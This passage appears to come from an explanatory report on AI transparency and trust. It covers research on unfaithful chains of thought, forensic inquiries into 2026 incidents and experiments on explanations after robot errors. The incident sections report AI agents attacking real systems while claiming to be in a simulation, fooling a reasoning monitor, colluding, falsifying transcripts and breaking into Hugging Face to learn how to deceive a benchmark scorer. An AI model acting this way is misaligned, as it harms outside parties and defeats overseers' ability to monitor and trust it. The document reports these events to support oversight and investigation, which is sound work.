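The researchers also trained models in artificial settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. In most settings, they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, replied to this line of research in August 2025. Its researchers noted that a model can follow a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so they used hints that required a long calculation to decode. The models then almost always wrote out how they were using the hint. Both results can be right, because a chain of thought is more informative about reasoning that a model needs to write out to reach its conclusion than about influences it can use in a single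 step.

For the calendar agent, then, the text would probably reveal a mistake in a long plan to rearrange a week of visits, but it might show nothing about why the agent picked the wrong line from a list of two.

Both studies used models that are now old and questions with known answers. After the incidents of 2026, researchers could examine the chains of thought of newer models that had done real damage over runs of 10 to 34 hours.

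### A stated reason that failed a test

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it described them as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

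Anthropic changed its mind mainly because of resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the original transcript and change the evidence it sees. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was a simulation, stronger signs of a real internet should have made it attack less often, but they made no meaningful difference. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm somewhat more often, in 17% of runs instead of 10%, but it generally carried on.

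The original chain of thought contained a clue to this. In several places, Mythos 5 found evidence that the internet was real and wrote only that its plan would succeed either way. Someone who searched the transcript only for the word "simulation" could easily have read these passages as support for the stated reason.

However, the model's stated reason, its belief that it was in a simulation, does seem to have mattered in the extreme case. When the researchers told the model unambiguously that its actions affected the real internet, it did not carry out the attack in any run. But over a wide range of evidence, its actions hardly depended on how likely a simulation was.

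Anthropic also showed the results of the model's actions, one by one, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. According to SC Media, the original model treated 1% as real and 72% as simulated during the exercise, and ignored the question for the remaining 27%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

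The gap between 1% and 79% probably overstates the bias. The original model had been told there was no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, but the fresh copies had not. A fairer comparison would use copies given that instruction but no task. Even so, the instruction can't explain why the model kept attacking as the evidence against a simulation grew.

Claude Opus 4.7's explanation held up better under the same kind of test. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but wrote that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its assumption that it had authorisation was reckless, because it almost never checked, but the assumption appears to have influenced its actions. A reader could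 not have told from the two transcripts which model's explanation would hold up better.

A single transcript can also mislead about how a model usually behaves. In the third incident, an internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words) testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it had reached a replica. It later correctly concluded that the systems were real and stopped at once. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the original stop may have been due to luck rather than a reliable safeguard.

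Resampling also has a weakness, because the model may recognise each rerun as a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a related model, appeared even more aware of being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But they did so only after writing, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world.

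The company also tested a monitoring program that reads chains of thought after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk. An unfaithful chain of thought can therefore hide an error even from a program designed to detect it.

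### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can study a model's activations without relying on what it writes about itself. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

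A false account of addition gave the model no advantage. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of the school method, separately from learning to add. A wrong explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding something.

Tracing examines the steps between input and output, unlike attribution methods such as SHAP. Researchers can check a traced step by suppressing the components involved and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. However, Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that people needed hours to understand the results for a few dozen words. An agent's run may contain millions of words.

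For long runs, researchers can make narrower measurements, such as whether the model's activations at a given moment resemble those that usually accompany a particular idea. This might suggest that the idea of a real internet was active while the model wrote about a simulation. But a pattern associated with "real" may also appear when the model is only discussing the possibility that the internet is real.

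The September assessment is an early example of using internal measurements to investigate a real incident. The measurements "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state warranted. They also weakly suggested that the internal research model had rationalised the evidence to continue its task. Anthropic claimed no more than that, and its case against the stated reason rests mostly on the resampling experiments and the fresh copies, with a little support from the internal evidence.

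In these cases Anthropic was investigating its own models. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can repeat part of the work, but they can't inspect the model's activations or restart the run without Anthropic's cooperation.

### METR's proposal for outside investigations

When an AI agent does something harmful, the action alone doesn't show why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the follow-up work needed to find out "model forensics", and notes that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. A company that investigates its own model has an interest in finding a benign explanation.

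On 28 July 2026 METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could do this work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says companies should keep a systematic record of such incidents and open the worst to investigations that outsiders lead or at least review in depth.

Some of the proposed questions are about what happened: which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies of itself, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The others are about what caused the behaviour, in particular whether a specific part of the training had rewarded it and whether the developer's planned remedies would address that cause.

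METR asked that investigators be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. To investigate causes most thoroughly, a developer could train a model without part of the data and see whether it still behaved the same way. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

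One test case dates from July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI allowed two researchers from the nonprofit METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

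OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of key actions, the agents' reasoning, any steps the agents took to conceal what they did, and any collaboration between them. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The table compares what METR had asked for in July with what they received.

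| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents; no access to the research model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board in the week of the attack |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training | Out of scope |
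| Weeks or months | Six days on site, in three visits |

OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the main model from its own researchers. Without that model, the investigators could not do the resampling that led Anthropic to revise its account of Mythos 5.

The quality of the transcript set depended on how OpenAI had selected it. On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 280 transcripts that OpenAI had picked. They later found that this set probably contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. On the last visit, they received almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. OpenAI had found this larger set with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

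To check that the larger set was nearly complete, they drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents try to trace each one to its author. The agents found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author in another six. The method is sound, and investigators of other incidents could copy it, because it measures what is missing without relying on the company's assurance.

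The transcripts gave approximate times for the beginning and end of each run but none for the actions in between, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. The agents had also falsified entries in some transcripts, though the investigators found only small-scale cases.

The dataset was also far too large for people to read. Besides the transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long, it included more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so the investigators had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

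These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to accept much of the rest. They warn that the agents often made errors and missed the most important findings. They think a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

The analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so the investigators worry that the summaries were too charitable about deception. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Anthropic's monitor had failed in the same way when Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule it out, since copies of the same model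 had taken part in the attack.

The inquiry's account of the agents' collaboration would have been much poorer if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned. The investigators at first thought a term that often appeared in the messages was a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the investigators understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

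### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main purpose the agents gave for the attack in their chains of thought was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Early reports had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions to the benchmark.

An estimated 30 to 40% of the benchmark's targets were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and many of the agents had such tasks. These agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

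To study motives, the investigators had an analysis agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It could assign several motives to each agent, and it classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

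These percentages are uncertain. Nearly all the agents expressed both interests, so the ranking depends on fine judgements by an AI system. The investigators found that system unreliable and had no time to check its classifications carefully. The two categories are also hard to separate, because an agent might have looked for another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer.

The agents' earlier behavior is better evidence for the conclusion. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most message board activity was about how to deceive the scorer or hide evidence of cheating from it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to steal one. This evidence comes from actions and messages as well as private reasoning, and it would be hard to explain if the agents had mainly been looking for solutions.

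The samples the investigators examined also showed that agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did. When agents reasoned about avoiding detection, they mostly considered automatic checks. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of an intention to deceive people, though they caution that they could have missed stronger ones.

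The impossible tasks partly explain the attack because they gave the agents a reason to cheat. In Ezell and colleagues' framework, they were a contextual factor. But they don't explain why the models attacked another company instead of giving up. Explaining that would require examining their training, which the inquiry could not do. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated messages from strangers as instructions. This hypothesis is plausible, but the investigators could not test it.

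### Criticism of the terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited verbatim excerpts from chains of thought to thirty. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred, and they paraphrased or omitted the rest. They marked important deletions and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That statement is valuable, but readers who want to judge the agents' reasoning for themselves often have only a paraphrase.

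Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits.

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". It excluded the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's planned remedies. He thinks the intrusion is probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist took part in the inquiry.

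Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, objected to secrecy as a reason for restricting access. She argued that outside experts already examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have intellectual property to protect, so AI companies could allow the same. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

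The inquiry's narrow scope weakens some findings more than others. The evidence that hundreds of agents collaborated is strong, because it comes from a nearly complete set of messages that investigators could trace to their authors. The account of motive is reasonably well supported for the week in question. But the inquiry gives no basis for judging whether OpenAI's models had done similar things for the same reasons in training, or whether the company's changes would prevent this from happening again.

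Anthropic gave METR wider access to investigate its four incidents. The eight-week agreement, which the two sides can extend, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The fourth incident shows the need for outside checks. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that it had gone undetected since January despite an earlier company-wide review. Anthropic found it while assembling transcripts for METR.

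OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR and three other organisations in November 2026. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company can still choose which employees some assessors speak to, and can withhold information from one assessor on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions come from the published terms. In October METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one it had proposed.

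## Why transparency is expected to build trust

After her fall in the hallway, the woman must decide whether to keep relying on her care robot. The IEEE committee wrote in 2016 that transparency builds users' trust because it helps them understand the system. Alan Winfield, the first author of the paper on IEEE 7001, gave the same reason in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). He also called transparency a foundational requirement for public trust and defended the "radical proposition" that people should always be able to find out why a system made a particular decision.

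Winfield did not explain how understanding leads to trust. A complete version of the argument needs four premises:

1. When a maker discloses information about a system, people can understand how and why it acts.
2. When they understand this, they can judge how reliable it is.
3. If they judge it reliable, they trust it.
4. Trust that they reach in this way is deserved.

Even if all four are true, transparency increases trust only in reliable systems. By the same reasoning, it should lead people to discover when a system is unreliable and trust it less.

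### From disclosure to understanding

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, point out that disclosure does not guarantee useful information. They give three reasons why people may be unable to see how an algorithm works: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the technical knowledge, or it is too complex even for experts. Disclosure removes only the secrecy. If the robot's maker published its source code and the weights of its neural network, the woman's daughter could not read them, and even an engineer who could might not find out why the robot mistook her mother for a heap of laundry.

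A defender of the IEEE principle could answer that unreadable files are not transparency, because IEEE 7001 requires information in a form its recipient can understand. This requirement makes the first premise true almost by definition, but it also makes transparency much harder to achieve, and a maker who has only published documents can't claim the benefit.

In *Black box medicine and transparency*, Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) use "transparency" to mean disclosure. They treat explanation as an act of communication, which succeeds only if the speaker knows what the listener wants explained and why. After the fall, the daughter may want to know whether it could happen again, while the insurer wants to know who chose the calling hours, so the same explanation is unlikely to satisfy both.

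People can also understand an explanation that is false. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) object that many post-hoc methods explain one program with another, so people need a reason to believe that the second program represents the first correctly. Using a third program to explain the second raises the same problem again.

This objection isn't decisive, because engineers can test an explanation by experiment without relying on another explanation. Anthropic did this with the reason Claude Mythos 5 had given for its attack. The objection is stronger for the user, because the woman can't run such experiments and has to take the robot's answer on trust.

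### From one decision to reliability

The IEEE principle concerns particular decisions, whereas reliability depends on how a system performs over many. For example, one model of care robot might miss one fall in 500 and another might miss one in five. If each missed a fall and truthfully reported that it had classified the person on the floor as laundry, a buyer could not tell from their explanations which model was more reliable.

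A trial could tell them apart. If a maker stages 300 falls and the robot recognises every one, it very probably misses fewer than 1% of falls, provided the staged falls resemble real ones.

Explanations are useful for checking that proviso. An afternoon trial would not reveal the ban on night calls, but an explanation of a single silent night would, and the family would learn something about eight hours of every day. An explanation that identifies a rule applies to every case the rule covers. One that identifies a misjudgement is less informative, because the family can't tell how often the robot will meet a similar rug.

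Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a distinction by the philosopher Creel that fits this difference. A person may know how an algorithm works as a whole, how programmers wrote it in code, or how it ran on one occasion. The "why did you just do that?" function shows the user how the algorithm ran on one occasion, but judging its reliability depends mostly on knowing how it works as a whole.

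In *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2020) separates claims about an algorithm from claims made by it. "This robot recognises 99% of falls" is a claim about the robot, and the evidence for it comes from a trial. "Nobody has fallen tonight" is a claim by the robot, and an explanation may help someone decide whether to believe it. Spiegelhalter proposes a four-part framework for evaluating both kinds of claim, modelled on the development of new medicines.

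### Trust without understanding

Most people who take a medicine do not know how it works, and most airline passengers could not explain how the autopilot holds a course. They depend on trials, licences and a long record of use. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observes that people who tell pollsters they mistrust the pharmaceutical industry generally go on taking its products, although they could refuse them.

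Durán and Jongsma defend this kind of trust with a theory called computational reliabilism. According to this theory, doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They don't need to follow its calculations. Durán and Jongsma's example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable:

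- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that the results are not an artefact of the way they built the model.
- The program and its methods have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts have assessed it.

Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and remain responsible for how they use them. The comparison holds for doctors, but the engineers who design scanners understand them, whereas nobody can fully follow the calculations of a large neural network. A closer comparison would be a medicine that researchers have shown to be effective in trials before anyone can explain how it works.

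A system that works well in one place may work less well in another. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a program that advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A robot that recognises falls in a bright test flat may likewise do worse in a dim hallway, so a buyer needs to know where and how the maker tested it.

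That already requires transparency, because trial results that a company keeps to itself give nobody outside it a reason to trust the product. If Durán and Jongsma are right, makers may not have to disclose how a system works internally, but they have to disclose more about its tests and failures. Durán and Jongsma present their theory as one that doesn't require insight into an algorithm's inner workings, but later in the article they call such insight "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that the algorithm is reliable. These statements are hard to reconcile, and Durán and Jongsma leave the relation between the two for later work.

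They also accept that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. An algorithm may correctly predict that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

The article drew several replies. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of its arguments compelling but still saw reasons to fear such algorithms. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say one common worry among their critics is that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

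The theory has another limit, which becomes clear after an error. Good trial results may be enough for a family choosing a robot, but the family can't learn from them why this robot stayed on its dock, and the maker can't learn what to repair.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The third premise, that people trust what they judge reliable, leaves out much of what they consider when deciding whether to trust. In a widely used model, people assess three qualities in the one they might trust: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles such as honesty). *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) applies this model to automated decisions.

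In the case of the care robot, only ability, which includes recognising a fall and placing a call, clearly belongs to the machine. Benevolence concerns the people behind the robot, and depends on whether the care provider blocked calls at night for the woman's sake or to spare its staff from false alarms. The provider's integrity can be judged by whether it told her about the block. A robot with excellent fall detection could therefore still deserve little trust because of the organisation that configures it.

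Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in this full sense. Many of them, Durán and Pozzi explain, define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as the other party's goodwill, commitment or responsibility. A patient may feel betrayed by a doctor who has acted against her interests, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a light bulb. Some philosophers conclude that people can only rely on AI systems. On one such account, apparent trust in a system is really trust in its designers and developers. Others believe that people can trust AI if trust is defined with fewer human qualities. Both views fit the broad definition of trust as willingness to depend, but the dispute matters in practice because people can't learn about anyone's goodwill from an explanation of the robot's image processing.

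Felzmann and colleagues suggest that a company may appear honest because it willingly discloses information. This would be a second way for transparency to build trust, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding what the company has disclosed. It is also risky because, as they note, customers may stay loyal to an open company even though a more accurate and less transparent system would serve them better.

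### Trust that is deserved

People typically trust an untrustworthy person when they know too little about them. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients probably trusted her because they didn't know this. People also sometimes refuse to trust someone who deserves it, for instance because of prejudice.

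Calibrated trust has to be specific to be of much use. O'Neill might trust her family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Similarly, the woman's robot may be good at calling for help by day and useless at night. If she trusts it moderately at all hours, she will depend on it too much at night and too little during the day. Her trust is calibrated if she relies on the robot by day and wears an alarm bracelet at night.

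Trust can also reach the right level by luck. Suppose she trusts the robot because it has a kind voice, and it happens to be very good at recognising falls. Her trust is correct but not warranted, because she would have trusted a bad robot with the same voice just as much. Warranted trust has to come from whatever makes the robot fit for the task. One test is whether she would have trusted the robot less if it had been worse at recognising falls.

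Plausible but unfaithful explanations fail this test in the same way as the voice. A robot that produces a fluent reason for every action does so even when it acts badly, so its fluency does not justify trust. The fourth premise therefore holds only if explanations are faithful and those from worse systems give people less reason to trust them.

An honest explanation of an error will then often rightly lower trust. When the woman learns that her robot makes no calls at night, she should depend on it less until someone changes the setting. The explanation has succeeded, even though it would count as a failure if success were measured by an increase in her trust. The same explanation can also raise trust. If her daughter concluded from the accident that the robot never works, it would give the daughter a reason to trust the robot more during the day.

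### O'Neill's objection

O'Neill argues that people who want to overcome a "crisis of trust" should aim for trustworthiness instead of more trust. Ordish and colleagues apply this warning to IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and to European and British guidelines that also prescribe transparency as a remedy for distrust. They consider it harmful to seek trust without trustworthiness. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, Spiegelhalter (2018) also follows O'Neill in arguing that organisations should not be trying to "increase trust". The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, 2020) called trustworthy algorithms "the obvious starting point" for building public trust in them.

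O'Neill also argues that disclosure can make people more suspicious. She considers deception, not secrecy, the main threat to trust, and transparency removes secrecy without necessarily reducing deception. It may even increase deception, because people who know that others will read what they write have a reason to be less truthful, as when employers write bland references. Disclosure can also produce more information than anyone can sort or check. Readers who can't tell which parts are true may become cynical even about the true ones, while still using the services they claim to mistrust.

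Makers of autonomous systems could behave the same way. If a company expects its robot's logged reasons to appear in court, it may prefer those reasons to be vague. A family that receives 10,000 lines of data and a reassuring summary from the company's lawyers may well suspect that something is hidden in the data.

O'Neill supports her argument by observing that trust seems to have fallen as transparency increased. This is weak evidence, because the two trends could have separate causes. In the same lectures, she also doubts that people trust less than before, since the polls show only that people say they trust less. Her explanation of how information that people can't check makes them suspicious is more persuasive. Felzmann and colleagues report that research on whether transparency builds trust has had mixed results, with government transparency lowering trust in some cases.

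O'Neill's criticism also applies more to some kinds of transparency than to others. The definition in IEEE 7001 already excludes deception and incomprehensible data, but O'Neill also argues that people should be able to trace information to its source and check it. A user's "why" function doesn't meet this demand by itself, but it comes closer if an independent investigator can compare the robot's answers with a log that the maker can't alter.

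Defenders of transparency can reply that people need evidence to tell trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones, and that someone has to disclose it. O'Neill agrees with much of this. Ordish and colleagues quote her as writing that transparency can make it easier to get the evidence people need "to place or refuse trust intelligently". Refusing trust is as important here as placing it. If the maker had told the woman about the ban on night calls when it delivered the robot, she could have decided not to depend on the robot at night and perhaps avoided hours on the floor.

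This is a better defence of the IEEE principle than the claim that transparency builds trust, but it assumes that people can act on what they learn. A tenant who has no alternative to the robot their housing complex provides gains much less from knowing its faults. Felzmann and colleagues warn that in such cases disclosure can shift responsibility onto users who cannot bear it.

### Users and the public

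The woman's trust in her robot differs from the public's trust in the companies that build such robots and the authorities that regulate them. Winfield wanted the public to have accessible accounts of how such systems work, much like science documentaries. He added that public trust in technology, as in government, requires accountability as well as transparency. People need to understand who is responsible when systems work and when they don't.

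A reader who commented on Winfield's post doubted that the public wants to look inside the technology. Millions of people eat burgers without going to see how they are made, the reader wrote, and assume that the right people are keeping an eye on things. This is probably true of most people, and it suggests that evidence of competent supervision builds more public trust than explanations of single decisions. But the assumption has to be correct. Winfield had argued in an earlier post that the tools for assuring the safety of autonomous systems barely existed, let alone the standards and regulation needed to build public trust, so a public that assumed these systems were properly supervised would have been like Alemi's patients.

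The two kinds of trust can also differ for the same robot. After a year with hers, the woman may know quite precisely what it can do, even if she has never heard of its maker. Her neighbour may refuse to have one because he thinks the maker hides accidents. An explanation of one decision might help her, but he would want to know whether anyone investigates accidents and whether the maker has to act on the findings.

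The Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open information, agrees with him. It argues that people should not by default trust algorithms with public impact, and should build a system of regulation, practices and organisations that they can trust. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* lists reasons for public distrust that explaining a decision can't remove, such as conflicts of interest between a system's designers and the people it affects. It also expresses doubt that transparency works for AI as it does for other institutions.

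Public trust in these systems is difficult to measure. Ordish and colleagues cite a survey by the law firm Baker McKenzie in which 47% of consumers trusted digital health products overall, but only 7% trusted algorithms that make diagnoses. O'Neill would ask what the same people do when they have a choice. Patients often have no choice because the hospital selects the software, and she thinks neither what they say nor what they do is then good evidence of trust.

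Her own remedy is for institutions to give an account of their work to independent examiners who have the time and experience to judge it. The public could then rely on the examiners' judgement without reading any logs, but it would still need to know, for example, who pays them and what the company allowed them to see.

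## What experiments show about explanations and trust after an error

The woman and her family will have to decide whether to keep using the care robot long before any independent examiner reports on the fall, with only the maker's explanation and their own experience to guide them. Researchers have staged similar situations in the laboratory since at least 2003. In these experiments, a machine makes a mistake, people receive an explanation, an apology, some other message or nothing, and the researchers measure how much they still trust the machine.

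### How researchers measure trust

According to Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, most studies of trust in robots use questionnaires, which are cheap, well tested and easy to repeat. Researchers can also observe behavior, such as whether people follow a machine's advice or hand it a task. Some record heart rate or eye movements, but these are hard to interpret because stress and trust don't have a simple relationship.

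People's actions may not match what they say about their trust. In their widely cited review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) wrote that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". A nurse who distrusts a delivery robot may still use it because she is busy, and one who trusts it may make the delivery herself because she prefers to walk.

Neither measure shows whether trust is calibrated. Suppose an employee of the care company reviews 100 calendar changes proposed by its software agent, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she approves 56 of the right changes and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she approves 72 of the right changes and 16 of the wrong ones. She relies on the agent more and makes more correct decisions (76 instead of 66) because the agent is usually right, but she also approves six more wrong changes. The explanations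 would look like a success in a study that reported only her trust, her approvals or her overall accuracy.

### Telling people why an aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and judged whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

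At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

The result supports the IEEE committee's 2016 claim that transparency builds users' trust, but it also shows that this trust can be misplaced. The explanation corrected students' overreaction to a few visible mistakes when the aid was reliable, but it led them to trust an unreliable aid more than they should have. People who can account for a mistake may stop counting it as evidence against the machine. To judge the aid properly, the students also needed to know how often it was wrong.

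### A delivery robot's excuses

Later researchers have compared explanations with other methods of winning back trust, or "trust repair". These are usually apologies, promises to do better, and denials, which shift the blame elsewhere.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tested such messages in an online simulation of a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, participants either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it themselves, and then did a counting task. The robot had a 75% chance of success on its own. After each failure, participants learned of the error and saw a message from the robot.

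The researchers assumed that a person's trust was either high or low at any moment, and used a statistical model to estimate from people's choices how each event changed it. The model produced these probabilities:

| Event | Example of the message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, denial | No mistake; nobody was there to take the delivery | 88% | 0% |
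| Failure, short explanation | Mixed up the room numbers | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | A smudge on the cameras; staff have cleaned the lens | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | Sorry; it won't happen again | 67% | 4% |

The long explanation was the best message for people whose trust was already low, while denial best preserved high trust. A successful delivery was twice as likely as the long explanation to restore trust.

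These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 16 people, after the researchers excluded three others who didn't seem to take the task seriously. Even if all 16 had sent the robot out alone in every round, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the messages were equally common. The 10% for long explanations may therefore reflect a handful of events. The robot also gave a message after every failure, so the study compared the messages with each other but not with silence.

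The categories also overlap. The long explanation included a promise that the fault would not recur. The denial gave as its reason that nobody was there to take the delivery, which would have been a faithful explanation if true. Mangalindan and colleagues similarly consider a truthful denial acceptable, but advise against one that shifts blame from a robot that was at fault.

The simulation had no lens or smudge. The robot's chance of success stayed at 75% regardless of what the message promised, so any trust the messages restored was not a response to better performance.

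Given the scoring rules, this trust also seems to have been bad for the participants. They earned 50 points for a successful solo delivery, lost 100 for a failed one, and got 30 for steering the robot themselves. At a 75% success rate, a solo delivery was worth 12.5 points on average, less than half as much as steering. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering. Steering took effort, so some people may reasonably have given up points to avoid it. But participants were told to maximise their score, and a message that persuaded them to send the robot out alone usually worked against that goal.

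The choices also show that trust and reliance can diverge. When the model classified people's trust as low, they still sent the robot out alone about half the time.

### A robot that refuses to help

A robot can also lose someone's trust by doing the right thing. In Webb, Huang and colleagues' *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, each player called the robot to help with a fire, but it didn't come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else out of the building, which the players couldn't see. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

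The players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game:

| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
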